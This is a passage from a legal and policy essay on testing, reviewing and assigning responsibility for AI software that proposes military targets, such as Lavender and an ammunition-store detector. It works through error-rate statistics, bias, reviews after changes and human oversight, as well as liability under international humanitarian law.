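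| Error rates by group and place | Separate rates for cities, villages and ports, and for bakeries, warehouses and schools |
| Conditions of use | Images less than a week old, and confirmation from a source the software does not use |
| Changes that trigger a new review | A new region or sensor, a lower threshold, retraining, or a new purpose |

The reasons for using particular features matter even when test results are good. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a system's success may be "more luck than judgement". For instance, if most training images of ammunition stores date from winter and most images of civilian buildings from summer, the model may have learned to recognise snow. It would then do well on any test using images from the same collection. Testers can check for this by running the model on a summer image of the same store, or by editing the snow out of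 a winter image, and seeing whether the score falls.

Article 36 requires a legal assessment, and Buchan stresses that this is not a technical review of a weapon's efficiency. An error rate is still legal evidence, however. Wolf writes that if a composite proxy has an extremely high false-positive rate and the operator does not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. At lower rates, the legal question is whether a feasible change would reduce the errors. Neither rule specifies a number, so a reviewer who approves the software has to explain why the measured rate is acceptable for its intended use.

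Reviewers judge the normal or expected use of a system and disregard possible misuse. This may explain why Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and the Gospel could have passed a formal review. They attribute the problem mainly to how the army used the systems, and to the volume and speed of the targets the systems produced. But reviewers can often predict such use. If software will propose 1,000 targets a day to ten analysts who each work eight hours, an analyst will have less than five minutes per target, even if the manual requires a longer check. A review should therefore treat hurried checks as the expected use.

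Buchan applies similar reasoning to "Where's Daddy?". He argues that because its purpose was to find people at home, reviewers would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful damage assessment before each attack. They should also tell commanders to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present.

### Building the test

Validation begins with ground truth from sources the software does not use. For the ammunition-store detector, that could mean visits to the buildings or reports from people who have been inside. Two analysts should classify each building separately and without seeing the software's score, which might sway them. If further evidence does not settle a disagreement, the testers should keep the case and report it separately. If they drop the 60 unclear buildings from a set of 360, they will have tested the software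 on only the 300 easiest.

Ground truth about people is harder to obtain. As with Lavender, the members an army already knows about may not be typical. The test also needs confirmed civilians, including police officers, fighters' relatives and others whom the software is likely to confuse with members. Confirming that somebody is not a member takes work that an intelligence service may have little other reason to do.

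The test cases have to resemble those the software will be used on. The testers should draw buildings at random from the area of intended use, with images as old and as blurred as those available in operations. They also have to keep the test and training data separate. If the developers trained the model on ten images of a warehouse and the testers use ten more of the same warehouse, the model may classify it correctly only because it was trained on that building. Testing in a different town and a later month gives a better idea of how the model will perform.

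Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, and say that simulations can't fully reproduce one either. These limits are a good reason to approve a system only for the conditions the test covered, but not to skip the test, because that would leave the system untested in known conditions too.

Testers should then add the analysts who will check the software's proposals, and have them work at the pace required in use. Wolf uses "detection rate" for the share of false positives that the analysts catch. If ten of every hundred flagged buildings are civilian and the analysts catch six, four stay on the list. Reviewers who assumed that the analysts would catch all ten would approve a procedure much more dangerous than they thought.

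Finally, the test has to allow for an enemy who adapts. Suppose the detector flags 100 buildings in its first month, of which 90 are ammunition stores and ten are civilian buildings. After several strikes, the enemy moves the contents of 60 stores into ordinary garages and starts delivering by day. The detector now flags the remaining 30 stores and the same ten civilian buildings, so its precision has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent with no change in the software.

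A team of testers can play the enemy and try to defeat the proxy, though nobody can predict exactly what a real enemy will do. The testers should try to make civilian objects look military as well as hide military ones. Buchan describes an attack that alters the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

### How many cases are enough?

If testers run the detector on 300 randomly chosen civilian buildings and it flags none of them, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the false positive rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, each building would have a 99 per cent chance of not being flagged, and the chance that none of the 300 was flagged would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. When a test produces no false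 positives, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence.

That may not be good enough. In the earlier example of 2.3 million civilians, the system needed a false positive rate of about 0.13 per cent to reach 90 per cent precision. To show a rate that low, testers would need to run the system on about 2,300 confirmed civilians (3 ÷ 0.0013), and it would have to flag none of them.

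Suppose the detector makes 30 errors in 300 cases. The observed rate is 10 per cent, but another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 7 to 13 per cent. The testers would need four times as many cases to halve its width.

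If the officers' 90 per cent figure for Lavender came from a sample of 300 people, and the check was otherwise sound, such an interval would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 errors in the list of 37,000.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred images of ten buildings are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. The calculations also assume that the labels are right. Suppose the testers check 300 flagged buildings against an old database that lists them all as military, although 15 have since become civilian. The testers would find no errors, and the error rate would appear to be below 1 per cent when it is actually 5 per cent. Checking 3,000 buildings against the same database would make the result look ten times more precise without correcting the error caused by the outdated labels.

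The figures also apply only to the conditions of the test. If the enemy changes its behaviour or the force moves to another region, testers cannot use the interval to estimate the new error rate, however many cases they tested.

### Errors that fall on one group

An average can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a system has learned ethnicity as a proxy, as in Wolf's example. Most targets in its training data belonged to group A, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians from that group but only 0.5 per cent of those from group B. If 90 per cent of the civilians in the test are from group B and the rest are from group A, the overall rate is 0.95 per cent, just under a limit of 1 per cent. In a province where all the civilians belong to group A, the system would wrongly flag 5 per cent of them.

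Deleting ethnicity from the data may not help, because a surname, language, style of dress or neighbourhood can convey the same information. Testers need a separate error rate for each group, with enough people in each to measure it. If a test includes only 30 civilians from one group, a system with a 5 per cent error rate for that group would make no errors on them in about one test in five.

Wolf suggests choosing features or methods that produce less bias, and training operators to recognise targets that the software has proposed because of bias. Operators also need time to check the targets. Even then, they can't be the only remedy, since automation bias may lead them to accept the software's errors, and some may share the prejudice behind those errors.

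The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that software used to detect civilians near a target may miss some of them, because populations vary in ethnicity, class, cultural practice, language and disability. For example, a program that uses phone signals to estimate how many people are in a building will undercount families who share one phone. This error affects the casualty estimate, and a test of target identification would not reveal it, so reviewers have to test each function separately.

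### When a change needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when someone materially changes it. Reducing a drone's weight to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks would. A change in the state's legal obligations would also require a new review. He rejects the view that states must review AI continuously throughout its life. Britain has said that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, and Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service.

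Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is no longer enough for machine learning, because models can change afterwards. Afina also sees a need for an iterative process in *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the development of targeting AI. Their disagreement with Buchan may be smaller than it looks. If each retraining can alter the proxy, each one may be a material change, and only testing the new version can show whether it is.

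A small technical change can be material in this sense. In the illustration based on Lavender, lowering the threshold from eight required features to seven left the model unchanged but reduced precision from 52 to 28 per cent. A system's purpose can also change without any technical work. Assaad and Dorsey use the term "intention creep" for what happened to Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video before operators, through experimentation, started using it for targeting. A label accurate enough to help an analyst search old footage may be too unreliable to use for nominating targets.

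In a workable procedure, the check would depend on what had changed. If the force keeps a protected set of test cases, engineers can run a retrained model on it before release, perhaps within hours. They would send the result to the reviewers, who would reopen the legal review if any group's error rate had risen above the approved limit. Using the model in a new region or for a new purpose would also require new test cases. The force needs to replace the test set from time to time, because engineers who repeatedly adjust a model until it passes may fit it to those particular cases.

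### Safeguards in the design and in the field

Assaad and Dorsey want militaries to apply systems engineering, the discipline that developers of aircraft and conventional weapons use to manage safety from first plan to retirement. They divide the work into four stages. In planning, staff identify the legal obligations. In design, they turn these into requirements, one of which is that people can explain and audit the system's outputs. During development, they test whether the system meets the requirements, and at deployment they train operators in the technology and their legal responsibilities.

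For the ammunition-store detector, the duty to verify present use could become a requirement that the software reject images more than a week old. Developers would build in the rule, testers would check that the software rejects an old image, and operators would learn what a rejection means. Each step is simple, but adding the rule later is much harder if nobody recorded the dates of the images.

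Assaad and Dorsey say that developers of military AI have often sidelined these practices in favour of speed. They rely mainly on reporting from Gaza and on the habits of the technology industry, and present little direct evidence of how developers tested particular systems. But their recommendation doesn't depend on this accusation. They also accept that developers probably can't build a safeguard for proportionality into a system's architecture. They want states to reject any system that can't support lawful use for its intended purpose.

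Logging is cheaper and easier to require. A log should record what the model detected, what the analyst concluded, the model version, the threshold, the age of the data and how long the analyst looked. Such a log would have let Central Command say whether AI contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, though logging does not prevent mistaken strikes. If the log also includes rejected proposals and shows that analysts approved 998 of 1,000, either the software is very accurate or the analysts are not checking properly. Reviewing a sample of the approved files later can show which.

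A software lock can prevent a unit in the field from running the system below the threshold that reviewers approved, unless a named officer outside the unit authorises it. Such a lock would have made it harder to lower Lavender's threshold on "a day without targets". However, it can delay engineers who need to fix a fault urgently. The lock could be one-sided, so that a unit may raise the threshold or switch off a feature at once, but needs approval to flag more people or buildings. If the same software also warns of civilians nearby, a higher threshold would make it miss more of them, so the changes that need approval have to depend on what each label is used for.

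No-strike lists record places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. Software can compare every proposed target with the list and block any match. This check is reliable for the places listed, but lists have gaps and outdated entries. If a region has 2,000 schools and the list contains 95 per cent of them, the check does not protect the other 100. An officer who takes a building's absence from the list as evidence that it is military would be using the list as another faulty proxy. The list works best when it is kept separately from the target database, by different people using different sources, so that a conflict between the two prompts someone to check.

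### Measures before the US Congress

Because the United States has not joined the Protocol, it is free to change its review policy, and domestic legislation could matter more there than in many other countries. In June 2026, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) in July. That month, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed senators' steps to regulate the Pentagon's AI in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military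 Use of AI* urges Congress to add robust safeguards to the bill for fiscal year 2027.

Human authority over lethal force is worth securing, but it does not by itself make a proxy more accurate. The officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's proposals had that authority, and a person probably made the final decision at Minab. A statute could also require a legal review of any software that nominates targets and a new test after each material change. The Pentagon could share the details with the congressional committees that oversee it while keeping them classified.

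Congress can also ask for test results without passing a law. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm. An official who answers that a system is "95 per cent accurate" should have to say how many confirmed civilians were in the test, where those people lived, who established that they were civilians, and whether the threshold in use today is the one used in the test.

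## Who should choose, configure, test and reassess the proxies

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). By the time a human makes that decision, other people have chosen the features, labelled the examples and set the threshold. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, points out that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options reach a commander at all. A commander may therefore never hear of an alternative that the software left out, even though they can reject a building it highlights.

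HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, says various international initiatives now recognise that people must keep sufficient control over decisions to use force. That principle doesn't specify who should formulate, configure, validate and evaluate a proxy, or how much the person who makes the final decision needs to know about that work.

### Cognitive agency

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a Harvard Law School paper, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) argue from two premises that existing law already contains part of the answer to who should choose, configure, test and reassess the proxies.

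Lewis and Sweeney argue that only human beings can administer the performance of a state's obligations under IHL. A state acts through people to whom it has given legal authority, so it can't meet an obligation by relying solely on a machine. They also argue that these people must exercise "cognitive agency", which they define as a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". This means that the people must be aware of the obligation, intend in good faith to perform it, and make sure that somebody or something carries out each mental task it involves to a sufficient standard.

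For proportionality, they derive eight such tasks:

1. Gather information about civilians in the area at the time.
2. Gather information about civilian objects there.
3. Gather information about the military advantage, and assess it.
4. Consider whether the information is good enough in the circumstances.
5. Work out the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects.
6. Judge how much harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage.
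7. Compare the expected harm with the advantage in the light of that judgement.
8. Refrain from any attack that may be excessive.

A casualty estimate helps with the first and fifth tasks. If staff treat a cutoff of 10 deaths as the answer to the sixth and seventh, they have skipped the third.

Lewis and Sweeney don't specify which tasks software may carry out. They expect some states to reserve every task for people and others to delegate many. But even if a program counted the people in a building better than any analyst, they would still require a person to take charge of the obligation as a whole. They also say "rubber stamping" an output would arguably not count as cognitive agency.

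The premise about human beings is fairly secure. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual states that persons, not weapons, must comply with the law, and Lewis and Sweeney found no state that claims otherwise. The premise about cognitive agency is easier to dispute. Lewis and Sweeney concede that the term has no recognised legal meaning, and they infer the requirement from how the law is supposed to work. A critic could reply, as one could to Woodcock's argument about proportionality software, that only results count, but the proportionality rule requires somebody to have formed an expectation.

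### An operator who can't see the features

An operator's screen might show a name, a photograph and the label "member", but not the features and threshold used to assign that label. Whether this operator is applying the legal test for membership depends on which account of human judgement one accepts.

On Lewis and Sweeney's account, an operator who simply approves the label is not performing the obligation. But their definition allows "one or more humans" to share the work. A lawyer who defined membership, a commander who accepted the threshold after seeing test results, and an operator who examined the individual case could perform the obligation together. All of them would need the state's authority, which a supplier's engineer usually lacks. If only that engineer knows the threshold, nobody with that authority has decided how much doubt to accept.

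The Red Cross holds that software may support human judgement but must not replace it. An operator who has independent evidence about the person can treat the label as one piece of information, but without that evidence the label has in practice replaced the operator's judgement. In an earlier statement, quoted by Lewis and Sweeney, the Red Cross also said that combatants cannot transfer their responsibility for these judgements to "a piece of software or an algorithm".

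Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, find the line between supporting and replacing "at best fluid". If a commander relies on software to say whether civilians are present, they ask, has it supported the commander's judgement or replaced it? For them, what matters is whether people carry out the delegated task, and use its result, in compliance with the law. They describe two lawful ways to use a recommendation:

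- The commander can rely on it, if the system is capable of meeting the legal standard and reliance is reasonable given everything else the commander could know.
- Staff can review it by hand. With an opaque system, they may have to collect and reassess all the reasonably available intelligence, which gives up most of the time the software saved.

Sari and Evans write that acting on a recommendation without either safeguard is "no better than flipping a coin". Commanders may rely on the people who developed, tested and reviewed the system instead of testing it themselves. Sari and Evans would therefore accept an operator who can't see the features, provided competent people have established that the output is good enough. Their disagreement with the Red Cross matters more for counting people than for proportionality, where both see severe obstacles to delegation.

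The IDF and some lawyers answer that analysts verify each target just as they would without AI. If an analyst really does gather evidence of membership and compare it with the legal definition, that analyst is applying the test and doesn't need to know why the software suggested the name. But an unchanged check does not give unchanged results. Take an analyst who rejects 80 per cent of the non-members on a list and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the members:

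| Members among 100 proposed names | Members approved | Non-members approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81 | 2 | 2% |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 18% |

The analyst is equally careful in both cases, but the lower threshold makes the approved list far less reliable. Even a diligent analyst can't know how much evidence to demand without knowing the software's precision at the threshold in use.

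This supports Wolf's argument that the law may require precautions outside the operator's control, such as measuring the error rate or raising the threshold. Operators' care does not excuse a force that omits a feasible precaution. On this view, an operator who can't see the features applies only part of the legal test, which is acceptable if other people have applied the rest.

### Formulation and the supplier's part in design

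Software can find features that distinguish known members of a group from other people, but it can't choose between the American and Red Cross definitions of membership. A lawyer has to explain whom each definition would include, and an official or commander with the state's authority has to adopt one. Intelligence analysts can then point out innocent reasons for a feature, such as a family sharing a phone, and engineers know which features the data can support.

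Developers may make assumptions that none of these people notices. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian who moves differently from the people in its training data. An operator who shares the developers' idea of normal movement is likely to miss the mistake. Greipl therefore thinks safeguards aimed at the operator, such as extra time, are unlikely to be enough. Someone who knows how disabled people in the area move and which aids they use could catch the problem earlier, when the developers choose the features.

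Suppliers often make these choices before any ministry is involved. Sari and Evans describe this happening in Britain, where start-ups increasingly build military AI with private money and then offer the finished product to the armed forces. The duty to review new weapons doesn't bind a company that works independently of the government, and in their view it may not cover some decision-support software. The law and ethics section of the Ministry of Defence's main directive on responsible AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law. The directive tells companies to get their own legal advice.

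Sari and Evans object that most firms in the sector are small and many have no lawyer of their own. Even a firm with excellent lawyers can't decide how Britain interprets its legal obligations. For instance, there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, so a firm that has to pick a number is making a decision that belongs to the state.

If the ministry discovers a legal problem after the product is finished, it has to pay for a redesign, restrict the product's use, abandon it or risk breaking the law. The more it has spent and the more urgently it needs the product, the more pressure it faces to interpret the law loosely. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out its own legal position for particular uses, turn that position into performance requirements, and give companies someone to consult. They suggest giving this work to the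 legal team that already conducts weapons reviews, with more staff.

A requirement to "comply with IHL" gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build. A useful requirement for membership software might be that two analysts must confirm every training example using an attached definition, and that employees of civilian ministries don't count as members without separate evidence that they fight. The supplier could follow these rules, and the ministry buying the software could check whether it had.

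Early guidance is difficult to give because detailed targeting criteria may be secret and a ministry can't advise every start-up individually. The ministry could publish general requirements and share the sensitive ones only with companies that have security clearance. Leaving the matter to the market seems riskier. Investors reward speed, and Sari and Evans note that Palantir accepts a responsibility to ensure that customers' legal obligations "inform" its products, which is not necessarily a promise that the products will comply.

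### Configuration and the operator's two checks

Engineers or the software can calculate how many members and civilians each threshold would flag. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many wrongly flagged civilians are acceptable to avoid missing fighters, so a commander should choose it, with a lawyer's advice on how much doubt the law allows. The commander who needs targets shouldn't have sole power to lower the threshold. A former senior American military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that about two weeks into any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared list and start demanding new targets.

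Configuration also includes deciding what operators will check. Wolf's two checks catch different errors.

The plausibility test, in which the operator judges whether a proposal looks right, can expose a corrupted record or messages that belong to another man with the same name. It is much less useful when the data are correct and the proxy is wrong. For example, the software may flag a civilian police officer because he is in group chats with militants and often changes phones. An operator who opens his file will find those same features and may become more confident in the mistake.

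Alternatively, the operator can check a feature that the software has not used. A payroll record showing that the man works for the civilian police comes from outside his phone data, so it can reveal an error even when the software has worked as designed. Suppose that the software flags 100 people, of whom ten are civilians. Two of the ten have corrupted records, and the other eight do show the features the software looks for. A plausibility test that catches every corrupted record removes two civilians. If the operator instead required a further feature found in 90 per cent of members and 20 per cent of the flagged civilians, this would remove, on average, eight of the ten civilians and nine of the 90 members. The military would therefore lose nine correct identifications.

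The added feature has to provide new information. An address that the software inferred from the same phone adds none, and the reported check that Lavender's targets were male could not identify men who had been flagged wrongly. The feature is itself a proxy, since a police officer may also belong to the military wing. As with other precautions, whether a force must use the feature depends on whether doing so is feasible.

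An operator who doesn't know which features the software used can't tell whether a check is independent of them, so an analyst and an engineer who do know should choose the check together. If the check works well, engineers may be tempted to add the feature it uses to the model. That could improve the model, but the operator would then need a different feature to check.

### Validation and the evidence on automation bias

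Engineers can run the tests and analysts can supply the ground truth, but a lawyer should confirm that the analysts' labels match the legal criterion. The supplier has to hand over its training and test records, but it is a poor final judge because it has an interest in making the sale. Software can run thousands of cases quickly, but a person with the state's authority still has to decide whether the measured error rate is acceptable.

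That rate should include the operators' performance, because they may trust the software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). People show algorithm aversion when they reject a program's advice even though they have reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university.

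The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could see all the relevant features, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The experimenters made the advice wrong only about half the time, so the rates when the AI erred were higher, estimated at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

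The reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, 44 per cent of them with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. The count therefore seems to include people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the AI, which isn't aversion.

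Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The "tested" advice was no more accurate, because the experimenters randomised which advice was right, though giving it more weight would be sensible if the claim about testing were true. Well-trained operators may therefore depend heavily on others to describe validation results honestly.

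The cadets could compare the AI's answer with the picture, but an operator often has nothing to check a membership score against. The study is therefore better evidence about checking a visible object than about approving a hidden composite proxy. The two groups also took part three years apart, so training may not explain the whole difference.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. Its two experiments gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a decision-support system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

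This suggests that soldiers don't automatically accept whatever a machine proposes. It doesn't contradict the officers who said they approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, because participants in an experiment have no superiors shouting for more targets. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an individual's automation bias from an organisation's fault in writing standing procedures that lead staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

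Rejecting more recommendations doesn't necessarily improve a target list. If 90 of 100 proposed targets are lawful and operators reject half at random, they approve, on average, 45 lawful targets and five unlawful ones, so the share of lawful targets is still 90 per cent. Explanations of the recommendations help only if they lead operators to accept more correct ones without accepting as many additional wrong ones. A validation report should therefore give separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations.

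Better software can also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the ammunition-store example, analysts caught six of the detector's ten errors, which left four. If an improved detector made five errors, but the analysts trusted it more and caught only one, four would still remain.

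Neither study isolates the effect of time pressure. Kahn and colleagues set short time limits for everyone and don't report the effect of the limits separately, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* mentions no comparison of deadlines. A force could measure the effect by giving similar groups of operators 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes for the same files, some with known errors. The result would also show whether delegation gives people time for legal questions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that it could, "in a perfect world". It won't if commanders use the time saved to process more targets. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a worry that soldiers who can blame the software will take less care. A test with no real consequences would probably miss this.

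### Evaluation across the life cycle

After a strike, analysts investigate what the target was and engineers trace why the system proposed it. The software can help by detecting changes in its own output. If it normally flags 1 per cent of a district's residents and suddenly flags 2 per cent, it can alert someone or pause. It can't determine whether more fighters have arrived or bombing has forced civilians to behave differently, so a person has to check, and the commander should be able to suspend the system in the meantime.

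What evaluators find should determine which task people return to:

- If most of the wrongly flagged people are civil defence workers, the definition or the labels are probably at fault, and the force needs to reformulate the proxy.
- If errors rose only after a commander lowered the threshold, the configuration needs to change.
- If operational errors are far more common than those in the test, the test cases were probably unrepresentative or the population has changed, and the force has to validate the proxy again.

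This is the practical case for the life-cycle approach, in which people exercise control from the first investment decision to the review after use. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) describes the life cycle as a "non-linear recursive process" rather than a series of steps. It argues that many of the greatest risks arise from interactions between technology, people and institutions. Greipl likewise wants lawyers to stop looking for control at one fixed point. Britain's idea of "context-appropriate human involvement" in autonomous weapons also includes developers, testers and reviewers. Assaad and Dorsey see more difficulty in how forces use such systems than in design or the initial assessment.

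Spreading control so widely may lead each person to assume that somebody else has examined the proxy. Best-practice guides such as *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) address policymakers, developers and users, but a particular system also needs a named person responsible for each decision.

Operators need a way to influence those decisions. Bode (2026) defines human agency as the intentional capacity to act and affect outcomes. An operator who can reject each police officer the system wrongly flags as a target, but can't get anyone to correct the label behind the errors, has that capacity only in individual cases. A force could require operators to record a reason for each rejection, and require engineers and lawyers to review the labels once the same reason has appeared, say, ten times.

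### Tasks and roles

The table below allocates these tasks based on the arguments above. The last two rows show where the positions in this debate largely agree and where they conflict.

| | Formulation | Configuration | Validation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Defines the legal criterion and advises whether the proxy fits it | Advises how much doubt the law allows | Confirms that the test labels match the criterion | Reconsiders the criterion and proxy when errors form a pattern |
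| Commander | States the operational need and accepts or rejects the proxy | Decides the threshold and the operators' checks | Decides whether the measured error rate is acceptable | Restricts or suspends use |
| Intelligence analyst | Labels examples and explains innocent reasons for a feature | Suggests features that the software has not used | Supplies ground truth; other analysts take the test as operators | Investigates what targets really were |
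| Engineer | Explains what the data can support | Calculates the effect of each threshold | Runs the tests | Traces errors to their source |
| Supplier | Builds to the state's written requirements | Makes the features and settings visible | Hands over training and test records | Reports faults and changes |
| Machine | Finds candidate features | Models the options | Runs large numbers of cases | Detects changes in data and output |
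| Largely agreed | The state, not the supplier, decides what IHL requires of it | People remain bound by IHL whatever they delegate | People need good grounds for relying on an output | Performance can change, so people must monitor it |
| Disputed | Whether software may make legal determinations if it performs well enough | Whether operators must know the features and threshold | Whether unchanged human verification is enough without separate precautions for the proxy | Whether the main difficulty lies in design or in use |

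## Who is responsible when a proxy is wrong

When software wrongly labels a civilian as a target and a force acts on the label, the state, individual soldiers or officials, and the company that supplied the software may all be held responsible. International law requires different proof against each. The table refers to the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Who answers | What someone must prove | Mental state required |
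|---|---|---|
| The state | Conduct that counts as the state's own broke a rule of IHL | None beyond what the broken rule itself requires |
| A soldier or official | The person committed, ordered or assisted a war crime, or failed as a superior to prevent or punish one | Usually intent and knowledge; recklessness on some readings; "should have known" for military commanders |
| A supplier's executive or engineer | The person assisted a crime that somebody else committed | Purpose or knowledge, depending on the rule |

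A state can therefore violate the law through a strike even if no individual committed a crime. The standard of proof also differs. The UN mission needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the Minab school was a war crime, whereas a criminal court must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt.

### The state

Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when its conduct breaches one of its obligations. Whatever its armed forces do in their official role counts as its conduct, even if they disobey orders. A claimant doesn't have to prove which analyst mislabelled a training example or which officer lowered a threshold, because all of them acted for the same state. A contractor's conduct also counts if it is carried out on the state's instructions or under its control. Even if the contractor's conduct doesn't count,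 the state is responsible for its own decision to rely on the contractor's software.

States are not liable for every civilian death. To show that a state breached its duty to verify targets, a claimant has to identify a feasible check that its forces left out, and the state can reply that the check would have taken too long. What individuals knew can also affect a state's liability, because the United States interprets the principle of distinction as excusing reasonable mistakes.

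A claim may also fail for lack of evidence. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had made no official statement about the Minab strike four and a half months after it. *If Israel won’t prosecute those responsible for the World Central Kitchen Attack* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) reports that Israel's army ended its inquiry into the 2024 drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers without a criminal investigation or an explanation. AI has no known part in that case, but the same silence would hide a faulty proxy if one had contributed to a strike.

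If nobody logged what the software did, even the state may not know. Central Command took this position on the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Judges can partly compensate for missing evidence. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice let a claimant state rely more freely on indirect evidence because the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the harm occurred. A court could extend that reasoning to a state that alone controls the logs. But the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

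### What an individual knew

Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities are almost always defined by conduct, such as directing an attack at civilians, rather than by result. A civilian's death therefore proves little by itself, and the prosecutor has to establish what the accused knew and intended when the attack began.

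When targets are chosen using a proxy, the knowledge needed to foresee that the attacks will kill civilians is divided among several people. The analyst who labelled the training data may know that the definition of "member" was loose, but not that anyone would use the labels to choose targets. The engineer may know the error rate but not the targets, and the commander who knows the targets doesn't know how often the proxy is wrong. It makes sense to combine their knowledge when judging a state, as with the analyst's note about the Minab school, but a criminal court judges each defendant on what that person knew.

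*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a likely defence, which is that an operator who accepted a faulty recommendation intended to strike the person on the screen but believed that person was a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy think this defence depends on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake. The Rome Statute is more generous to defendants. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required mental state, so an honest mistake can lead to an acquittal even if it was careless.

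Software doesn't always make guilt harder to prove. Scharf and Bazzy also describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, whom an experimental tool had located by analysing his phone calls. The military went ahead despite internal warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. An investigator assessing whether the strike was proportionate could start with those warnings and who received them, without understanding how the tool worked.

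### Accepting a known error rate

Suppose an officer knows that one in ten people on a list is a civilian and orders attacks on everyone on it. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough for a war crime.

The narrower view rests on Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, but awareness that it might occur is not enough. On this view, an officer who thinks each target is probably a fighter does not intend to attack civilians. Chatham House sees limited scope for guilt unless the people involved know that a system mischaracterises civilians. It adds that the gravity of an international crime weighs against liability without fault.

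The wider view rests on Additional Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, that word covers recklessness, meaning that a person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal followed this interpretation in 2003, when they convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. An officer who knows a proxy's error rate and attacks anyway arguably accepts that the attack may hit civilians.

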